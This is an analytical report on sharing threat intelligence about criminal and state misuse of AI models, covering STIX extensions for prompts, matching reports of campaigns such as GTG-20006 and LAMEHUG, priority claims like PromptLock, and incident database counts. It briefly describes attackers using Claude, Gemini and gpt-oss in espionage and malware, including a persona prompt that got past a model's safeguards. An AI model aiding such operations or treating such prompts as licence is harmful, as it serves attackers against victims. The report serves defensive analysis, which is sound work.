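An analyst who converts Anthropic's cautious phrase "consistent with" into STIX can either leave the confidence field empty or choose a number. If they enter 50, recipients may wrongly think that Anthropic estimated a 50% chance.

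### Why prompts make poor indicators

In a misuse case, the prompt is often the most direct evidence of what the attacker wanted. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, security researcher Thomas Roccia argued that threat reports should include prompts. He complained that Anthropic's March 2025 report contained neither prompts nor any other indicators. With the help of AI models, he then guessed what the criminals might have typed and wrote rules to detect such prompts. The rules may be useful, but no outsider can tell whether they would have caught the people in the report.

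A server address either matches or doesn't, and an attacker has to rent another server to change it. Prompts are much easier to change. An attacker who asks for "a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice" could instead ask for "a friendly note to a customer who is late with a payment". The first wording also matches requests from many honest businesses. dogesec, a small maker of threat intelligence software, points out that even invisible changes to a text can defeat exact matching.

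Prompts can also contain private information. In AWS's February case, publishing the prompt that contained the victim's network map and passwords would have helped other attackers. When criminals use a stolen key, the same account may contain the rightful owner's business documents. An investigator would have to read and edit each prompt before sharing it, which takes time.

Publishing a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards helps other AI companies, which can test it on their own models, but it helps criminals just as much. Anthropic published only a small sample of the techniques that Chinese companies had used to extract Claude's reasoning. Google published part of a prompt in which a spy told Gemini that it was an expert in router security. This trick is so common that publishing it probably did little harm, but it is also too common to help identify who used it.

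Even a harmless and distinctive prompt would not help the hotel in the phishing case, because the hotel has no record of what the criminal typed. Only an organisation that runs or monitors an AI service can search for prompts. The main exception is a prompt stored inside a malicious program, as in LAMEHUG, because any security company can search files for it.

Roccia's tool, NOVA, tries to solve the rewording problem by searching prompts for keywords and fixed patterns, comparing their meaning with known examples, and using a language model to judge them. Comparing meanings would probably catch the "friendly note to a customer", but it would also flag more prompts from honest bookkeepers. A language model can take more context into account, although replacing the model may change the answer.

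### Extensions for AI and patterns of behaviour

STIX has no standard object for a prompt, but users can add their own through an extension definition, a file that describes the new object. OASIS requires this method for all extensions and warns that future versions of STIX might not support the older way of adding custom fields. dogesec has used an extension definition to build a proof of concept with a new object called "ai-prompt".

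The object contains only the text of the prompt, and the analyst's judgement goes in a separate indicator that points to it. The indicator records the analyst's view of what the prompt was for, with a level of confidence and, if possible, an ATLAS technique. If the analyst later learns that a security tester wrote the prompt, they can change the indicator without changing the object. However, the sample indicator relies on an exact match, so it fails if someone rewords the prompt.

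OpenCTI, a widely used threat intelligence platform, can already handle such objects. Its developer, Filigran, offers a connector that imports prompts from PromptIntel, a shared collection of hostile prompts. For each prompt, the connector creates an "ai-prompt" object and an indicator, and adds a NOVA rule if there is one. This makes prompts easier to exchange between OpenCTI users, but other products may not support the object.

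A common extension would help only if many organisations adopted it. OASIS already has a repository for extensions, and its committee decides what to include. In April 2026, a committee member from Luxembourg's incident response centre wrote in OASIS's *Implementation observation concerning STIX trust-score modelling* (2026) that the committee planned to discuss maintaining a repository of common extension definitions. Other fields are further along. OASIS's *RSA 2026 Panel Proposal on STIX Extensions* (2025) mentions two projects that extend STIX, SATIS for threats against space systems and DAD-CDM for disinformation.

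MISP is easier to extend because users can submit templates for new objects, and the project usually adopts those that fit existing uses. According to an MISP update, its galaxies also include a copy of ATLAS, so an analyst can attach an ATLAS technique to an event without building anything new. MITRE publishes *ATLAS* (2026) as a machine-readable file with a version number, which makes it easier to copy.

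Patterns of behaviour are more promising than prompts because attackers find them harder to change. Guru and colleagues are developing signals for long sequences of actions taken without a person, for AI agents that decide for themselves where to go next in a network, and for agents connected to hacking tools. The cycle in which GTG-20006's agents rebuilt programs that had been detected is one such recognisable pattern. The sequence would stay the same even if the instructions were worded differently every time.

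STIX patterns can express simple sequences, such as one event following another within a certain time. MITRE's Attack Flow project, which builds on STIX, can describe how techniques depend on each other. But neither has a standard way to record that an AI agent chose the next step. An AI company that wants to share the GTG-20006 pattern would have to describe it in prose, and the recipient's engineers would have to write their own detector.

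Behaviour patterns also raise false alarms. Professional testers rebuild programs to see whether security products notice them, and the attacker in the Sophos case claimed to be doing this. A match therefore gives an AI company good reason to have someone review the account, but not much reason to ban it automatically.

### What AI companies publish

The AI companies' threat reports are still mostly documents for people to read. None of the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft discussed here appears to come with a STIX file or a MISP event.

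| Company | Form of the report | Technical data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Web page | Indicators in prose and lists |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Web pages and PDFs | No indicator lists in the June and July reports |
| Google, May 2026 | Web page | Tables of ATT&CK and ATLAS codes, but no list of indicators |
| Microsoft, February 2024 | Web page | Nine categories of behaviour, but no addresses or file fingerprints |

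Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI on this point and notes that security teams can use Anthropic's indicators. For the dating apps, for example, Anthropic gave a server address, the month it saw the address in use, and the technical names of two apps. However, it puts brackets around the dots in addresses so that nobody opens them by accident, and a technician has to remove the brackets before searching. The names of GTG-20006's programs are harder to use because a name such as "PowerChrome" may not appear anywhere in the file.

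Recipients can convert such reports themselves. SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes manual extraction as slow and inconsistent, but simple software can reliably find items with a fixed format, such as addresses. Language models can also work out how the items are related, for instance which server belonged to which program, though they may get some relationships wrong. Every recipient also has to repeat work that the publisher could have done once.

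A company can avoid most of this work without STIX. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, attached the indicators for one of its security bulletins as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open. Anthropic could do the same with the lists in its reports. It also shares technical indicators privately with partners in government and industry, who may receive them in a better format. The dental practice and the driving school are unlikely to be among those partners.

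## Several reports of one operation, and claims to be first

The template by Sidhu and colleagues keeps follow-up reports under one case number, but this works only if everyone knows that the reports concern the same case. When reports use different names for an operation, someone has to compare them to establish that.

### How to match two reports

A name in a threat report can refer to a program, a campaign (a series of attacks with a common purpose) or the group behind it. One group can run several campaigns, and several groups can use the same program. The analyst therefore notes what each name refers to, then compares five kinds of evidence:

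1. **Indicators.** A file fingerprint or a domain that the attacker registered is strong evidence if it appears in both reports. A leaked AI key is weak evidence, because unrelated people may be using it.
2. **Dates.** The periods of activity should overlap or follow closely on each other. The dates of publication don't matter.
3. **Victims.** A named organisation in both reports counts for much more than a shared country or industry.
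4. **Tools.** A program that only one group seems to have is good evidence. Free software that anyone can download is not.
5. **Attribution.** This comes last because it is a conclusion from the other evidence, and two careful teams can reach different ones.

The analyst then records the match at one of three levels:

- **Certain:** the reports share an indicator that only the attacker controlled, or a publisher with its own evidence states that the two names mean the same thing and the details agree.
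- **Probable:** several distinctive details agree and nothing important contradicts them, but there is no such indicator or statement.
- **Possible:** the reports share only general features, such as a common technique or a suspected sponsor.

The record should also state whether one reported operation is only part of the other, and date the judgement, since new evidence may change it.

General features deserve little weight because groups copy each other. In device code phishing, an attacker starts a login and tricks someone else into approving it on a genuine Microsoft page. CyberScoop's *Threat researchers spot ‘device code’ phishing attacks targeting Microsoft accounts* reports, for example, that the security company Volexity saw three Russian groups using this technique in January 2025. Volexity accepted that the three might be one group but tracked them separately because they operated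 differently.

### LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL

LAMEHUG, as CERT-UA named it, and Google's PROMPTSTEAL are certainly the same program. Google said so in November 2025, and its account agrees with CERT-UA's on the model, the hosting service, the kinds of files stolen and the disguise as an image generator. Google also published the two prompts, so anyone with a copy of LAMEHUG can compare the wording.

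It is less clear whether CERT-UA and Google saw the same attacks. Google identified APT28 using the program against Ukraine in June 2025, while CERT-UA learned of the emails to government bodies on 10 July. Google named no victims and did not describe those emails, so they could have been a second wave. But the program, country and suspected group are the same, and the dates are only weeks apart, so the two reports count as one program and probably one campaign.

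### GTG-20006, Midnight Blizzard and CaptiveCrunch

GTG-20006, Anthropic's Russian spying case, is harder to match because at least three companies described parts of it. The security company ReliaQuest published the earliest of the three accounts, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It describes attackers who took control of guest Wi-Fi equipment in hotels and conference centres and redirected guests to pages that imitated Microsoft's. Microsoft published *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) on 31 July, and Anthropic published its report on 10 September.

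ReliaQuest and Microsoft certainly described the same campaign. All four domains and all three server addresses in ReliaQuest's list of indicators also appear in Microsoft's, and the attackers had registered the domains themselves.

Yet the two companies' assessments pointed to different Russian intelligence services. Capraro and colleagues thought the methods resembled those of APT28, which belongs to military intelligence, but did not attribute the campaign to it because they found no shared servers or code. Microsoft also saw the resemblance but attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. An analyst who compared the attributions before the indicators might have counted the same campaign twice.

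Anthropic's report is a less exact match. Anthropic refers to CaptiveCrunch as Microsoft's name for a method of theft and malware delivery, whereas Microsoft uses it for a campaign. Since two groups can use one method, the reference alone does not settle the question, but other details support a match:

| Evidence | Anthropic on GTG-20006 | Microsoft on CaptiveCrunch and Storm-2945 |
|---|---|---|
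| Dates | Stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 | AI-assisted phishing since February 2026, hotel attacks since early May |
| Way into the hotels | At least three suppliers of guest Wi-Fi | Similar equipment and management systems, possibly through shared services |
| Programs | One named CloudSyncSvc; others block security updates | One posed as "Cloud Sync Service"; another blocks antivirus updates |
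| Phones | Android and iOS | Signs of attacks on Android |
| Email accounts | Device code phishing, then registration of the attacker's own devices | The same |
| Targets | Mainly Ukrainian officials, diplomats and drone makers | Travellers; the wider group targets governments and diplomats |
| Attribution | "Consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard | Part of Midnight Blizzard |

The hotel attacks in the two reports are probably the same. The name CloudSync is the most distinctive shared detail, because two groups that copied the same methods could also produce the other similarities. A file fingerprint or attacker-controlled server on both companies' lists would confirm the match.

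The match covers only part of what GTG-20006 did. The group also took over WhatsApp accounts and stole identity records in North Africa, and neither was part of the hotel campaign. Calling GTG-20006 "Midnight Blizzard" is therefore too simple. GTG-20006 is probably the same actor as Storm-2945, which Microsoft judges to be one part of Midnight Blizzard.

### Why companies keep their own names

This one operation involves a confusing number of names:

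| Name | Used by | Refers to |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic | The actor behind a set of Claude accounts |
| Storm-2945 | Microsoft | A part of Midnight Blizzard |
| UNC7005 | Google | The same actor as Storm-2945 |
| Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | The larger group |
| APT29 | Many companies and governments | The larger group |
| Cozy Bear | CrowdStrike and many journalists | The larger group |
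| CozyLarch | Volexity | The larger group |
| CaptiveCrunch | Microsoft | The hotel campaign |

SecurityBrief UK lists UNC7005 and Storm-2945 as names for the same actor, but the companies have reasons to keep separate names. Anthropic groups accounts that seem to belong together, while Microsoft groups servers, programs and break-ins, and the two sets may only partly overlap. If Anthropic adopted Microsoft's name, it would be claiming that the two sets are the same. If that were wrong, analysts would have to go back through old reports and separate the evidence again.

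Microsoft has the same problem with its own names. Microsoft (2025) described a new group of phishing attacks in February 2025 and gave it the provisional name Storm-2372, which let the company warn customers early without guessing who was behind the attacks. On 31 July 2026, more than 17 months later, the company added that it now considered Storm-2372 part of Midnight Blizzard.

Companies also have a commercial reason to use their own names. A memorable name in a headline advertises the company that invented it, and customers get used to seeing that company's names in its products.

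Attempts at joint naming have produced translations between companies' names rather than a common set. In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a table linking their names for the same groups. They had already reconciled their names for more than 80 of them, and Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks agreed to contribute. But a table can only link groups that the companies have already agreed are the same, so it is less useful for a new operation, which is when defenders most need it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was among the partners announced.

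Public catalogues also match one company's name for a group to another's. Malpedia, a reference work on malicious programs and the groups that use them, has a separate entry, *Storm-2945*, for an actor it describes as part of Midnight Blizzard. Keeping the entry separate makes it easier to correct if Microsoft changes its mind, but it also affects counts. ThreatRoundup's *APT29 Stopped Breaking In and Started Asking for Your Login* (2026) summarises a profile by the security company CYFIRMA, which lists 28 campaigns by APT29 since 2008 and five more that it ties to the group through sub-clusters. The total is 28 or 33, depending on whether a reader accepts those links.

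### PromptLock and four other claims to be first

In August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware and named it PromptLock. The program sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model wrote scripts that searched a computer, copied selected files and encrypted them. ESET's researchers had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, but no victims, and they wrote from the beginning that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. The press release's headline was less careful and called PromptLock "the first AI-powered ransomware", without "known".

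PromptLock was a prototype that researchers at New York University (NYU) had built to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. They called it Ransomware 3.0. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion began when they uploaded it to VirusTotal. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) reports that the researchers then contacted ESET. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET discovered the mistake two days after its announcement. ESET added a correction to its article on 3 September.

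In the correction, ESET maintained that "our findings remain valid". The technical findings were valid, since the program used an AI model and worked as ESET had described. But many readers would take "ransomware" to mean that criminals had made the program, when in fact NYU researchers had. The researchers could have prevented much of the confusion by putting a notice and a contact address in the file.

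Other claims of priority have needed less correction:

| Claim | Claimant | Date | Wording | Evidence | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | ESET | August 2025 | "the first known AI-powered ransomware" | Seven files and their prompts | Identified as an NYU prototype; ESET kept the claim |
| MalTerminal | SentinelLABS | September 2025 | Possibly the "earliest known example" of malware with a built-in language model | It relies on an OpenAI service address withdrawn in November 2023 | None known |
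| PROMPTSTEAL | Google | 5 November 2025 | "our first observation of malware querying an LLM deployed in live operations" | The program, its prompts and its use against Ukraine | None known, but CERT-UA had published in July |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | 13 November 2025 | "the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign" | Anthropic's records of prompts and commands | None known, but researchers doubted how much the AI had done |
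| Attack program for an unknown flaw | Google | 11 May 2026 | "For the first time, GTIG has identified" one "that we believe was developed with AI" | The style of the code and an invented severity score | None known |

### What "first" can mean

An attack tool can be the first that someone built, found, used on victims or described in public. Most of these claims are compatible once the claimant specifies which. For malicious programs that consult a language model while they run, the known record looks like this:

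| Meaning of "first" | Earliest known case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Built | MalTerminal, probably before November 2023 | The withdrawn service address in its code |
| Found | PROMPTFLUX, early June 2025 | Google's own account, published in November |
| Used on victims | LAMEHUG, also called PROMPTSTEAL, by June or July 2025 | Google and CERT-UA |
| Described in public | LAMEHUG, 17 July 2025 | CERT-UA's advisory |

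SentinelLABS can therefore be right about MalTerminal while Google is right about PROMPTSTEAL. The publication date is the only date outsiders can easily check. If a company announces in November that it found something in June, readers have to trust its records.

Google's claim about the attack program in May 2026 covers only what its own analysts had identified, so it is also compatible with a case that Anthropic published later. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The attack worked against at least four sites. Google thinks it may have stopped the criminals in its own case before they used their program. If "first" means first used on victims, the hacktivist therefore has the stronger claim, although neither company gives exact dates.

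The claim that GTG-1002 was a first depends on the word "espionage". Three months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described a criminal operation that used the same tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That case doesn't contradict the claim, because extortion is not espionage. Without that word, the claim would depend on how much more of the work the AI did by itself in the later case, and outsiders cannot measure that.

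Three versions of these claims cannot stand beside the rest of the evidence:

- ESET's headline conflicts with MalTerminal, which is probably almost two years older and lets its operator choose ransomware. "First known" was accurate in August 2025, because SentinelLABS did not publish its discovery until September. "The first" is wrong, unless ransomware that a model writes on request doesn't count as AI-powered ransomware.
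- In its November 2025 report, Google put the heading "First Use of 'Just-in-Time' AI in Malware" above a more careful sentence about what its analysts had identified. As a statement about attacks on victims, the heading may be right. As a statement about all malicious programs, it conflicts with MalTerminal.
- PromptLock cannot be both the first AI ransomware made by criminals, as some readers understood it, and a university prototype.

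All three problems arose from dropped qualifications such as "known" or "our", and two of them began in headlines.

### Incentives and the case for competition

Being first brings a security company press coverage and customers, and brings a university attention for its research. These rewards encourage companies to publish quickly, describe their discoveries in the broadest terms they can defend, and avoid mentioning competitors. Google's full report on PROMPTSTEAL gives CERT-UA's name for the program, LAMEHUG. On the same day, Joyce (2025) repeated the claim of a "first observation" in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for Google's business customers, but mentioned neither CERT-UA nor LAMEHUG. A customer who read only the newsletter would credit Google with a discovery that CERT-UA had published 111 days earlier.

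But companies might publish less if they get no credit. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, on the coverage of Anthropic's September report. Agranovich expected some journalists to write that criminals had used Claude without adding that the public knew this only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he warned. Google also publishes such reports, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is plausible. A company can avoid bad headlines by staying silent about misuse of its model, and credit for the discovery is one of the few things it gains by publishing.

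Competition also improves the evidence, because rivals examine each other's findings. ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that used Gemini to keep itself open on a victim's phone. Google credited ESET, examined the program again and found that it could do much more, including pressing buttons on the phone by itself and preventing the owner from removing it.

In the hotel campaign, ReliaQuest warned the public eight days before Microsoft did. It had found fake login pages and activity going back to at least June. Microsoft then dated the hotel attacks to early May, described the malicious programs that the attackers installed and proposed a different culprit. If the companies had first agreed on a single account, travellers might have waited longer for a warning, and outsiders might not have learned that the attribution was open to dispute.

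The drawback is that readers have to put the accounts together themselves. Publishers can make this much easier by naming earlier reports and including indicators. For example, Google identified PROMPTSTEAL as LAMEHUG in a single clause, which saved later readers the work of matching the two.

### How relayed findings create false confirmation

Reports of the same operation confirm each other only if they rest on separate evidence. When several publications repeat one finding, readers can mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

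Treating copied reports as independent can make a claim seem more certain than it is. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source has an 80% chance of reporting it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One report raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. Two independent reports raise it to 94%, and four raise it to 99.6%. If three of the four copy the other one, the probability stays at 80%.

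Something similar happened with the hotel campaign. ReliaQuest had written that the methods were similar to APT28's but had declined to name a culprit. *APT28-linked campaign hijacks hotel Wi-Fi for logins* (Lagonsin, 2026), published on 27 July 2026, presented this similarity as a link in its headline. The article appeared on at least four news sites, for readers in Britain, New Zealand, Asia and the United States. Someone who found all four copies in a search might think the link to APT28 was well established. On 31 July, Microsoft attributed the campaign to a different group.

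Repeated details can show that one report is passing on another's findings. On the same day as the article, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) reported that the campaign had been active since June in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, the same month and places that ReliaQuest had given. Microsoft, which had its own data, gave an earlier start. A report that has no date, victim or indicator beyond those in an earlier one probably adds no evidence, even if it comes from a government.

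Relayed reports can also remain in circulation uncorrected after the original is updated. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025) passed on ESET's discovery on 28 August 2025, with a headline that made the stronger claim that this was the "First-Ever" ransomware of its kind. It also wrongly described the program as using prompt injection, when ESET had reported only prompts stored in the program. Anyone who saved the notice that day would have needed to return to ESET's article a week later to learn about NYU.

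In its November 2025 report, Google listed PromptLock among the malicious programs with new AI features that it had detected that year. It labelled the program an experimental proof of concept but did not mention that NYU had made it. NYU Tandon then wrote in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* that Google's report featured PromptLock and that its findings "confirm" that attackers were building similar programs. PROMPTSTEAL supports that conclusion because real attackers used it, but PromptLock, as a university prototype, does not. The accounts from NYU, ESET and Google all describe that same prototype, so they don't count as three separate cases.

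Partial dependence between reports is harder to spot. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation of the hotel campaign, and Anthropic described its own attribution as consistent with public reporting, which by then included Microsoft's. But each company also had its own evidence, Microsoft from the attackers' servers and programs, and Anthropic from their Claude accounts and a Russian-speaking operator. Their agreement that the attackers were Russian spies is therefore stronger evidence than one report but weaker than two independent ones. Neither company has published enough about what they exchanged for readers to judge how much weaker it is.

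## Public incident databases and what their counts show

A public incident database can also overcount if its editors log two articles about the same event as separate incidents. Editors have to make this judgment thousands of times, and journalists and policymakers then cite the totals as evidence of how much harm AI does.

### From a news article to an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the editors' own short account of an event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. An entry takes shape in five steps:

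1. Someone submits a report. Anyone can do so.
2. An editor checks that it describes a specific event, that AI contributed to it, and that someone suffered harm or nearly did.
3. The editor searches for the event in the database. If it is already there, the report joins the existing incident. A second newspaper's article or a later lawsuit does not create a new one.
4. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims. In a misuse case, the deployer is usually the attacker.
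5. The editor dates the incident by when the harmful event happened. The date of the article is a last resort.

The editors record allegations without investigating whether they are true. The editors also depend on a small group of volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. If a few of them lost interest, the count could fall even if no fewer incidents occurred.

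Some of the database's rules exclude cases of misuse. AI counts as a contributor only if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. In the invented phishing case, the criminal could have written the invoice reminder unaided, so a strict editor might reject the case even if a newspaper had mentioned the chatbot. Near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. An attempted voice-cloning fraud counts if a bank clerk stops the transfer, but a request that a model refuses usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database therefore omits most refusals, which are probably the most common near miss at AI companies.

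The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost fully automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the data come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. To find duplicates, software selects the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

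AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. This is a serious problem for counting crimes, since an arrest or trial can follow months later. The page also gives two different figures for new incidents and hazards per day, "around 10" and "on average 30".

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions. In the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm, so a secret break-in does not count until someone reveals it.

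The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by risk, cause and severity. It collects no cases of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same cases twice. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in October 2024, is a private exchange. Organisations submit incidents involving their AI systems, and participants receive anonymised data. This arrangement may encourage companies to share attacks they would not announce, but outsiders cannot count or check the cases.

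| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor (AIM) | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Whatever the AIID includes |
| Sources | Submissions, mostly news articles | News articles from Event Registry | The AIID |
| Editing | People | Language models | A language model, with spot checks by people |
| Duplicates | Editors add new reports to existing incidents | A model compares summaries; late coverage often becomes a new entry | Same as the AIID |
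| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents by the middle of the year | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by the middle of the year | 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* |

### The share of misuse

The AI Incident Database publishes a classification of 988 incidents under MIT's scheme. "Malicious actors and misuse" is the largest category, with 283 incidents, or 29%. Of these, 193 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 concern disinformation, surveillance and influence. The other six concern cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The fraud group also covers plagiarism and humiliating or sexual images.

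The share of misuse depends on which label the analyst uses. The same classification labels 416 of the 988 incidents (42%) as intentional, and MIT puts the figure for its larger dataset at about half. Intentional harm is not always misuse in the sense of a customer breaking the rules, because a government or company can deliberately use its own system in a harmful way.

Six incidents of hacking and weapons cannot be a realistic measure of AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic banned 832 accounts in one year for breaking its cyber rules, although an account is not an incident and many of the banned users may have harmed nobody. Fraud is more likely to be reported because its victims talk to journalists and anyone can recognise the fake videos, whereas victims of hacking seldom learn that the attacker used AI.

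The classifications are uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a language model to judge whether incidents matched precise questions, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People agreed with each other at an average of 0.56 on driverless cars and 0.68 on chatbots. The model's agreement with the people was slightly higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. The test was small, but it suggests that disagreement among people is at least as much of a problem as the model's errors.

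### Misuse cases in the databases

Three well-known misuse cases are all in the AIID, though not in equally useful form. AIM's rules suggest how it would treat the same cases:

| Case | AI Incident Database | Likely treatment in AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025 | Present; the entry describes AI at work across "roughly 30 targets" | One entry for the November coverage, perhaps another for coverage of the June 2026 study |
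| LAMEHUG, disclosed by CERT-UA in July 2025 | Present, but without the technical data | Possibly two entries, because Google described it as PROMPTSTEAL in November |
| Four cases in Anthropic's March 2025 threat report | Merged into Incident 1054 | Probably merged too, if journalists covered the report as one story |

The AI Incident Database's wording on the espionage campaign could lead a reader to count 30 victims, although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The editors also do not always merge cases. Two accidents in July 2026, in which Claude models harmed real companies during security tests, are numbered separately, as 1627 and 1628. The current guide also allows one entry for a campaign and another for a single attack within it, so one operation can add two incidents to the total.

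A search by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much duplicates can affect counts. They looked for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. These are malfunctions rather than misuse, but the databases handle both the same way. For 2025, AIM, the larger database, returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AIID returned 12 matches, six of them individual cases.

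An entry also gives little indication of the number of victims. The same researchers found 21 AIID entries from 2025 about investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). A language model estimated that between 23 and 970,166 people had lost money in them, a range so wide that the number of entries is almost useless as a measure of harm.

### Why counts rise

Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had already passed that of 2024. Globaia, citing Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. The growth is real as a description of the database, but a count depends on three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often the harm reaches the database. An invented example shows how they combine:

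| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful events per million users | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 150 |
| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 20% |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 30 |

The count triples even though harm per user halves. Total harm still rises by 50%, so there are more victims despite the lower rate.

All three factors have probably changed. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. AI companies' threat reports have also given journalists new cases since 2024. In November 2024, AIM switched from traditional machine learning to language models, and the OECD then began reclassifying older entries. Counts from before and after that date can be safely compared only once both follow the same method.

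*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 109 incidents added to the AIID between February and April 2026, but some had happened earlier. Anyone measuring a trend should therefore use the incident dates and allow for recent events that have not yet been added.

MIT found that fraud, scams and manipulation made up a growing proportion of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion caused by unreliable systems fell. A growing share doesn't show that fraud itself increased, because reporters may simply have lost interest in other AI failures. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes whose shares of coverage are rising, intermittent or declining. These shares measure which harms the press is writing about, and other harms may be the ones spreading.

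#### Comparing harm with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to distinguish greater use from greater danger. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure in two periods and compares their growth. The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. If exposure falls, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls too. The analyst makes no classification when the data are too poor.

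The method works well for driverless cars, because American companies must report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave "mitigating" a probability of 91%, though the researchers chose the size of those errors themselves.

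For misuse, the method mostly reveals gaps in the data. The researchers tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. In Verizon's figures, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two consecutive years, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But most entries did not state the firm's size, and no source recorded whether the attackers had used AI. The number of attempted attacks was also unknown, because attackers do not announce them and victims rarely report failed ones. The researchers were right not to infer a trend from these figures.

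Deepfake investment scams were also impossible to classify, although the data were better. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. About 4,400 of them mentioned AI, and these reported losses of $632 million. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation. If that still holds, the number of victims is about 20 times the number of complaints. But nobody knows how many people received a scam message and ignored it.

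A useful denominator for a misuse rate is the number of attempts, or at least the number of people or accounts examined. For fraud, researchers could regularly ask a random sample of people whether they had received a scam message and whether they had lost money. An AI company could review a random sample of accounts twice a year, using the same criteria each time. Its misuse rate would then not rise just because a new classifier caught more people.

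#### Treating incidents like an outbreak

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing AI harms in phases, as health agencies did with the COVID-19 outbreak because they had to act on late and incomplete case numbers. The six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, "endemic" (persistently common) without effective countermeasures, endemic with them, and rare with them. The paper's statistical model corrects incident counts for late reporting, growing AI use and press attention before assigning a phase.

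They tested it on driverless cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123. The researchers then used each source to assign every month to a phase. The assignments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may come from scope, since the AIID also covers other states and cars under human supervision. Even so, an analyst could not have reconstructed California's collision record from the AIID alone.

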